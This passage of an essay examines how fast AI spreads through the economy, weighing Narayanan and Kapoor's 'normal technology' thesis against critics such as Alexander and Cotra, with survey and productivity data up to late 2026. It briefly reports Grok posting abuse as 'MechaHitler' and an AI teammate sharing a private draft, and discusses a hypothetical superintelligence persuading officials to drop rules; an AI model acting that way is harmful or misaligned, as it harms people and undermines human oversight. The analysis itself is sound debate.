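Britain had the designs but did not make the same gains. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War but far below the American rate in the 1920s. Britain had lost export markets, and its currency was overvalued. David and Wright also point to schooling. American employers could hire high-school graduates who were quick to learn new routines, while in Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them.

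An American manufacturer with a perfect plan for an electric factory in 1900 would still have had a working old factory, and so a reason to wait. Better knowledge might have shortened the wait by making the new factory more profitable. In the earlier example, a design that cut running costs from $75 to $65 a unit would lower the full cost of the new factory to $85. That is less than the $90 needed just to run the old one, so the owner should replace it at once. But a better factory design would not have sped up the construction of power stations.

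The owners in Sialkot had the new die but relied on their cutters to judge it. If they had been able to judge it themselves, they might have seen sooner that it was worth changing how they paid the cutters. The owners and cutters would still have had to agree on who got the savings.

A good plan would have helped the French spinners most, because they were starting from nothing and would have avoided building many of the mills that later closed. But nobody could have given them one in 1800, because British mill owners were still working out how to run a factory.

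## The case that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electric power spread through American factories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they predict that its transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They describe this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. Their view is also partly advice, because they want people to treat AI as a tool they can and should keep under control.

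The argument is that AI affects the world only when people use it, and that a new capability must go through several stages before it is widely used. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Many of these limits lie outside the technology, so improving the technology does not remove them.

### Effects come from use

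Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this claim very weak and acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological. It still matters for forecasting, because predicting when AI will reach some level of ability does not settle when that ability will affect the economy.

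How much people use AI matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They object that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. They note that in April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs based on a strange formula, and that four popular chatbots recommended the same formula when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI, but if an official did get the formula from a chatbot, one short session would have affected trade with most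 of the world.

Nobody has shown that this happened, but the objection does not depend on it. Hours of use are a reasonable guide to productivity, because savings add up task by task across millions of workers, but a very poor guide to a technology's influence on a few powerful people.

### A speed limit at each stage

In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure of progress and its own limits. He divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organizations and society.

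| Stage | Measure of progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability | Herding of researchers around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | The work of turning an ability into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | Users' learning and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

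Conformity among researchers has held AI back before, when they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Alexander and colleagues agree that conformity could slow AI research but see little sign that it has. This is probably the weakest of the limits, and by November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

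Their case about products rests on the difference between passing a test and doing a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten is impressive in a demonstration, yet few people would trust it with a credit card. Narayanan calls this the capability-reliability gap.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, questioned this in a published conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She suggested that unreliable agents may lack just one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. An advance in those abilities could then make many products reliable at once, with no need to perfect each one separately. Narayanan replied that a long delay was likely but not logically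 necessary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further than Cotra and argues that people blame slow diffusion when the AI actually lacks the capability.

This part of the case is now the most dated. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), they and three colleagues discussed Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for withholding the code and the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but also described growing evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

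### Deployment is not diffusion

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that people who called AI's spread unprecedented were usually describing deployment. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but many may never use it, or use it only for trivial things. Before ChatGPT began choosing its "thinking" models automatically, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

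They were especially critical of a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. A social network is of little use until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalog and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work, so the chart cannot show whether the usual obstacles to diffusion have weakened.

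Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has removed one old cause of delay. In the 1990s, many people waited years for computers and internet access to become affordable, and meanwhile got some practice at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people can use new capabilities as soon as they hear of them, so they have to keep deciding whether each one is worth the effort. They think instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, while making it feel dramatically faster.

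They do not measure how small the effect is, and it probably varies. A supermarket in the 1970s had to spend a lot before it could scan anything, so cheap access would have let it start years earlier. Factories that already had electric motors were waiting for new buildings and machines, so cheaper motors would have helped them much less.

Alexander and colleagues think AI also needs less adaptation than earlier technologies, because it is general and humanlike enough for a lawyer to consult it much as they would a paralegal. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman argues more broadly that firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, while a capable enough AI might adapt itself to the job. He also notes the main difficulty, which is that much of how an organization does things is not written down. A new paralegal learns this over months in the office, so the comparison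 holds only if AI can do something similar.

### Caution where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow adoption in high-stakes work is an earlier study they wrote with colleagues. It listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do. Courts use such predictions to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime, insurers to set prices, and child-welfare agencies to flag likely abuse. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked facts about each person. Few use newer machine-learning methods, and none use transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

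Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in every situation. Law reinforces this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

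Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, a company that sells patient-record software to hospitals. The tool warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported these failures in 2021, after checking the tool against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in about 7 percent of the stays. The tool raised an alert in 18 percent, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

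The sepsis tool gives hospitals a reason to be cautious about adopting such tools, but it is weaker evidence that they actually are. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues published their results. They had adopted it quickly, based on tests that turned out to be a poor guide.

The other systems may also use old methods for a simpler reason, which is that newer ones predict little better. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Salganik, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a regression with four variables. If the same is true of the behavior courts try to predict, a court has little reason to replace its old regression, just as some farmers in the 1920s kept their horses because the tractors then on sale were not yet worth buying.

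Alexander and colleagues consider the examples outdated because they reflect the 2010s, when predictive tools were among the few known uses of AI. A hospital had to approve the purchase of such a tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anybody. Alexander, who practices medicine in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes medical colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask a chatbot to check it for red flags. Lawyers use chatbots in similar ways, and some have been caught citing cases that a chatbot made up.

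On this view, the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and they tolerate many errors. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most work is mundane even in high-risk professions. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but its survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Alexander and colleagues cite another study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The two figures are so far apart that the surveys must have used different questions or sampled very different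 doctors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think doctors can sensibly use AI for a second opinion, since even an unreliable AI can help catch mistakes. Doctors remain responsible for their decisions, and malpractice law and professional codes give them strong reasons not to hand those decisions over to AI.

Many professionals started using AI without waiting for an institution to approve it, as Alexander and colleagues point out, and this removes a step that delayed the barcode for years. But a doctor acting alone can improve only their own work. Changing how many nurses a ward needs, or who may prescribe a drug, still requires a decision by the hospital or a change in the law.

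Newman suggests that bold adopters might force others to follow. A new firm, or a country with few rules, could use AI aggressively and take business from cautious rivals, much as Uber did by ignoring taxi regulations. Something like this happened in French cotton spinning, where productivity rose mainly because better mills replaced worse ones. But it took more than thirty years, even though anyone with money could enter the industry. Competition is much weaker among hospitals and does not exist among courts.

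### Limits that better AI would not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not slowing the job down, since earlier software had already made those parts quick. Regulation or other outside constraints often hold up the parts that remain slow. In law and science, faster work can also feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off and the case may take longer.

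Proponents of this view often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction. Narayanan does not attribute the profession's growth to any specific skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. However, the Mayo Clinic adopted AI eagerly, so its experience does not show that AI spreads slowly, only that heavy use can leave a profession intact.

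Alexander and colleagues expect the outside limits to matter much less because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They wrote in 2025 that this would begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so little stops them from adopting each new model immediately. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, such as by influencing officials to cut red tape.

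This scenario requires only two other groups of early adopters, governments and armies. Alexander and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also cite $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but the contracts are evidence of deployment at most, since they do not show how soldiers use the systems.

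Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove an outside obstacle by improving its own design, though they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Their reply is convincing when the obstacle is an unbuilt power grid, but less so when it is red tape, because officials can change rules quickly if someone persuades them to. Alexander and colleagues have no example of AI persuading officials in this way, but the history of electricity cannot rule it out, because electricity, unlike AI, could not draft laws or argue for them.

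### Redesigning the institutions

By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on changing these limits. They and the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani launched a research organization, STABL, to study what holds back AI's effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published with the launch, sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks on its effects.

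Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the bottlenecks to its adoption seriously. They expect capabilities to advance rapidly, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast AI spreads. People who stress only AI's power expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a view Kapoor and colleagues find among many heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics. People who stress only the bottlenecks treat today's professions and procedures as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

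They want to redesign institutions rather than simply defend them. In response to the objection that clinical trials would delay drugs discovered with AI, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster. They also criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

Their view of AI self-improvement has changed too. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. The 2026 essay takes the possibility seriously and promises regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research, the results of which can't be checked automatically. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly.

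This position makes the forecast of decades less certain. If governments can shorten the delays by reforming institutions, the pace depends partly on whether they choose to. They can put off reform for a long time, as they have with air traffic control, but a government that feared losing a war or an industry might move much faster.

### The last job and the first disaster

Cotra thinks she and Narayanan are asking different questions. He mostly asks how long AI will take to change every kind of work, which depends on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts. She asks when AI will first have an explosive consequence somewhere, which depends on the least cautious adopters.

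The first organization to adopt a technology can do so decades before the last. Suppose 1,000 organizations adopt a technology at times that follow a bell curve, with an average of 20 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. The first would typically adopt it in about year 4 and the last in about year 36. There would then be about 4 years to prepare for what a single reckless user could do, even though the whole economy would take decades to change.

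Cotra worries most that AI companies might use their best systems almost entirely for more AI research, releasing few useful products that would warn everyone else. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes AI must learn much of what it needs through deployment. He predicts that the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. Cotra also thinks the first explosive consequences are especially likely to come from harmful uses, because regulation and people's preferences don't hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones.

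Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted much of the distinction for harmful uses. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the labor market but considers AI's dangers far from normal.

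They rely on other obstacles to contain those dangers. Someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, special equipment and tacit know-how, and governments can make the materials and equipment harder to get. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers do. But schools and small hospitals would adopt these defenses as slowly as they adopt other technology, so slow diffusion could make some attacks more dangerous.

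### What would count against the thesis

Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his mind, and Cotra and Narayanan discuss several possible observations:

- A general-purpose personal assistant appears in 2025 or 2026 that can send emails and book flights well enough, without special setup, for Narayanan to want to use it. An agent that did such tasks reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell would also impress him.
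- Developers create a real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- AI companies begin to let their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

Narayanan said that the last of these would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. It is the only one that concerns adoption, specifically by the companies best placed to manage it. The other two would mainly show that AI can become useful without years of practice in the field, but even a perfect assistant might take decades to change how a hospital works.

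Narayanan and Kapoor later made the thesis harder to test. In September 2025, they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their views, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They also said that anyone who shares their account of how technology affects society already accepts the thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, criticizes the original essay for claiming to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, and then defending its propositions anyway.

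The claim that transformation will take decades is testable, unlike the near-truism that AI must be used to have effects. Large gains in output per worker across many industries within a few years would count heavily against a timeline of decades, especially if hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions had reorganized their work to get them. Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that the world of 2027 will look pretty much like that of 2025.

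However, slow growth over the next few years would not refute Alexander and colleagues. They expect the major change to follow recursive self-improvement, which, in their 2025 forecast, might not begin until 2035. Sarma and colleagues note that people who expect rapid change can also point to electricity, which transformed industry even though it took decades to raise productivity.

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could establish. Better surveys could show how often doctors let AI influence a diagnosis, and access to AI companies' internal records could show how much authority their systems have. Experiments could also test whether an AI trained mostly in simulations can handle a real client. But nobody can yet test whether a superintelligent system could persuade a government to set aside its own rules.

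Even if everyone accepted the same adoption figures, they would still disagree about whose adoption matters. Productivity depends on what most firms do, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to look at typical users and how much they use AI. A dangerous weapon or a runaway research program might need only one adopter, so Cotra is right to look at the boldest adopters in those cases. An economist and a security official could therefore reasonably disagree about how much time is left.

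## How far AI has spread by late 2026

The August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cited found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Many more people use it now, but the two measures still give very different impressions. People who expect rapid change tend to cite the number of users, while people who expect slow change tend to cite the amount of use.

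### People who use it

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming repeat that survey every quarter with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. They draw respondents from an online panel and weight the answers to match the population by age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, then say whether they use it for their job and whether they use it for anything else. There is no minimum level of use, so someone who rarely uses ChatGPT can still count as a user.

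In August 2026, 60.8 percent of this age group used generative AI, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The share in May was 62 percent, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In samples of this size, a fall of about one point could easily be due to chance. Nearly 90 percent of users turn to these tools every week, but only a quarter do so every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

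The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives 45 percent for late 2024 rather than the original 40 percent, so growth since then has been slower than the original figure suggests. There were about 0.8 users for each non-user in late 2024 and about 1.55 in August 2026. In the epidemic model, that increase implies a b of roughly 0.35 a year, not far above the average of 0.29 for the 21 older innovations that Manuelli and Seshadri compared. The estimate would be higher if some people will never use AI, since fewer potential users would then remain. Even so, AI's spread was far more unusual in the first two years after ChatGPT's release than in the next two.

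Surveys of AI use at work differ by about ten percentage points. Bick and colleagues found that 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. In Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees, reported by Tom's Hardware, half used AI at work at least occasionally and 13 percent used it daily. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives 55 percent for March. Its survey asked about 11 specific tasks, such as writing and searching for technical help, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. Stanford's researchers mention a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work fell.

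### Comparison with the PC and the internet

AI reached large numbers of Americans faster than personal computers or the internet did. In their original comparison, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39.4 percent of adults used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas 20 percent had used the internet after two years, or PCs after three (Harvard Crimson, 2024). The early difference at work was small. About 28 percent of employees used generative AI in 2024, while PCs took three years from the launch of the IBM PC in 1981 to reach 25 percent (The Decoder). The gap has since widened, and Harvard researchers now calculate that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

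Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reaches a similar result from a longer history. Extrapolating the trend from earlier technologies to 2022 gives a median adoption time of about ten years, with a variation of about five years depending on how many users count as adoption. ChatGPT's weekly users grew to equal 10 percent of the American population in just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later.

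These comparisons depend on the starting date. AI reached 44 percent of workers less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while PCs took about eleven years from 1981, so AI took about a third as long. Measured from the technical breakthroughs instead, AI took about 14 years from the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, and PCs took about 21 or 22 years from the microprocessor in 1971, so AI took about two-thirds as long.

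Cost also explains some of the difference, since most office workers in 2022 could open ChatGPT on a computer they already had. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people start using a technology sooner when it is cheap to deploy, but much weaker evidence that people now learn or firms now reorganize faster.

### Hours of use

Bick and colleagues changed how they asked about time after August 2024, so their original figure for hours is not comparable with later ones. In the newer series, the share of all work hours spent using generative AI rose from about 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Harvard's tracker puts the share at 5.3 percent for August. One lower quarter does not establish a decline, but the figures don't show a rapid increase either.

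About 40 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in a given week, so the 5.3 percent of all work hours spent using AI comes to roughly five hours per user in a 40-hour week. Average hours per user have stayed about the same since November 2024, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. Respondents also estimated how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Their answers imply a saving of 2.1 percent of all work hours, or about two hours a week per user.

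As agents take on longer tasks, hours of use are becoming a worse guide to how much work AI does. An employee who spends ten minutes giving an agent a job counts as using AI for ten minutes, even if the agent works for six hours. People may also overlook AI features inside ordinary software, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates of adoption as a lower bound.

### The same job, with and without AI

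Bick and colleagues showed each survey respondent the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which they did and which they regularly used AI for. The economists combined four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, and found adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70 percent in only about one in six. It did not exceed 70 percent for any single task.

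| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work (%) |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 |
| Software developers | 78.8 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 11.3 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3 |

Researchers have tried to predict AI adoption by scoring how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which is little for fast-food workers and more for receptionists, who handle a lot of text. These scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, and people with a lot of autonomy use it more. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have fewer technical skills or face stricter rules about private data. Use among managers rose from 49.6 percent to 71.9 percent in the year to the second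 quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

Many people who do the same tasks differ in whether they use AI for them, and learning may be one reason. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs include a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Both findings would make sense if starting to use AI takes some effort but each further use takes less. If so, people should use AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

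### Whether users get better with practice

Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) looked for signs that people get better with practice at using the company's AI model, Claude. It sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after the report also allowed for the model, the country and the type of use.

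People who had used Claude longer also brought it harder work and went back and forth with it more, while newer users more often handed over a whole task with one instruction. These habits could be skills learned through practice. However, Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may favor the way experienced users write.

The bigger difficulty is that people who get poor results tend to leave. Suppose half of new users succeed 70 percent of the time, the other half succeed 50 percent of the time, and nobody ever improves. If 90 percent of the first group and half of the second remain after six months, the average success rate rises from 60 to about 63 percent. Departures alone could therefore produce most of the gap Anthropic found. Following the same people from their first week would distinguish the effect of learning from the effect of departures.

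### Firms

The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey of AI use by firms. Every two weeks it writes to 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million, so each business hears from it once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Only about 10 percent responded during a recent supplement on AI, but that was still about 117,000 businesses (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

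The Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to more than 17 percent. Under the new wording it rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, keeping the old name in parentheses. The new name seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

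Other sources give much higher figures for firms, largely because they count different firms and different kinds of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data, apparently from the corporate-card company Ramp, whose customers are not representative of American business. Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, takes its figure for organizations from a McKinsey survey in which large companies are heavily represented.

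| Source | Firms covered | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American employers outside farming, one vote per firm | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same firms, weighted by number of employees | The same | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| FRED Blog | Businesses in the payment data | Paying for an AI product | More than 50% (September 2026) |
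| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms of the executives surveyed | Active use of AI | 69% (published February 2026) |
| McKinsey | Organizations of the managers surveyed | Regular use in at least one function | 88% (2025) |

The Census Bureau's main figure understates how much of the economy AI has reached, because it counts a café with three employees as much as a bank with 30,000, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison calculates that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. But even McKinsey's 88 percent could reflect very light use, because a firm counts as using AI if one department has a chatbot.

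Among the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52 percent, and production and distribution were among the least common. Two-thirds of these firms used AI only to help people with tasks.

The firm surveys probably miss some use by employees. Bonney and colleagues found that firms where workers used AI for their tasks employed 41 percent of the workforce. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used AI themselves. The two figures are consistent only if every employee at the firms Bonney and colleagues counted used AI, which is very unlikely. The surveys cover slightly different employers, but the likelier explanation is that the person who fills in the Census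 form often doesn't know whether colleagues use AI. If so, many workers have adopted AI before their firms decided anything about it.

### Small teams and large companies

In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), published on November 30, the management professor Ethan Mollick writes that executives at very different companies describe the same pattern. By their accounts, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI than they were a year earlier, and finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. The rest of the company has not sped up. The small teams do work that belongs to the legal, marketing or sales departments, which leads to fights over who decides what.

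These are executives' impressions, not measurements, and executives are likely to notice the most successful teams. But large gains in a few small teams are consistent with a small gain for the whole company. If five teams of three people in a company of 10,000 each did ten times as much useful work as before, the company's total output would rise by only about 1.4 percent.

Mollick attributes much of the problem to AI being a "single-player" technology, which one person uses alone or to direct several agents. A company that gives everyone a powerful AI therefore gets thousands of private assistants but no better way of working together. AI products that join a team have trouble with its unwritten rules. Researchers at Google gave more than 20 teams an AI teammate for five months, and it did a lot of useful work. But when someone casually asked how a poster was going, it posted a link to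 the unfinished draft, which the poster's owner had not wanted anyone to see. This suggests that models still lack some abilities that office work requires, in addition to whatever their users have yet to learn.

At the other extreme, Anthropic has rebuilt much of its work around agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Individual employees, tracked over time, also produced more as they adopted new tools.

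The bottleneck at Anthropic is now people's attention. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to keep track of the agents. Wilmers and colleagues think the company could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. Anthropic shows that a firm can reorganize around AI within a few years, but it has unusual advantages, including staff who build the technology and no long-established procedures to replace. Its sales figures also partly reflect soaring demand for AI, which would have made selling easier whatever tools the staff used.

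### Effects on people's work

Workers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment, the research organization METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks with AI actually took 19 percent longer.

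That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data suggest that AI has since begun to save programmers time. In February 2026, METR reported on a larger trial with 57 programmers. Those from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered both estimates unreliable because many programmers had avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

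The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. When employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, the share who did rose from 47 to 83 percent. Users said they saved about 3 percent of their time. Yet by the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent.

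The Danish study is good evidence about wages and hours in the first two years. It is often cited as evidence that AI has had little economic effect, but it did not measure output. A worker who saves an hour and does something useful with it makes the firm more productive, even if their pay and hours don't change. The study also ended before agents became widely useful.

Firms report few effects so far. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's latest supplement, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the last six months, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. The executives, who on average used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three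 years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

### Productivity figures

American output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the previous two years and close to the average since the late 1940s.

Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is little evidence of AI's effect either way, because AI's expected contribution is still too small to pick out. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers reported that generative AI saved about 1.75 percent of all work hours in the third quarter of 2025 and 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If those reports were accurate and people spent all the saved time on equally useful work, AI would have added about 0.35 percentage points to the year's productivity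 growth. Other factors often change annual productivity growth by more than that. The time savings and the growth rate are both 2.1 percent only by coincidence, since the first is AI's total effect so far and the second is one year's growth from all causes.

Measured productivity could also understate AI's value while firms are still reorganizing, as the J-curve predicts, but wasted spending would produce much the same figures. Even productivity growth of 3 percent would not have proved that AI was responsible, because a few fast-growing industries or a change in who was working could have caused it.

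Skeptics also point to company accounts. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector. He cites flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies, excluding seven large technology firms. This is evidence against large gains for shareholders, but the figures could leave out gains that competition passes on to customers. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and then its prices, each may sell more while earning the same revenue and margin.

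Executives who spoke to Peck mostly blamed the way companies work. Programmers write code faster, one consultant said, but firms are no quicker to decide what to do with it. Some banks have held back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer did not want. Training staff better would not remove that obstacle, since somebody has to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

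### How quickly other developers catch up

New abilities spread from one AI developer to another much faster than firms change how they work. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gave about the same figure in December 2026.

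This lag between AI models resembles Comin and colleagues' estimates of how many years other countries were behind the United States, but they compared actual use rather than test scores. A model can match a rival's test scores and still be less reliable in practice, and the test comparison leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released.

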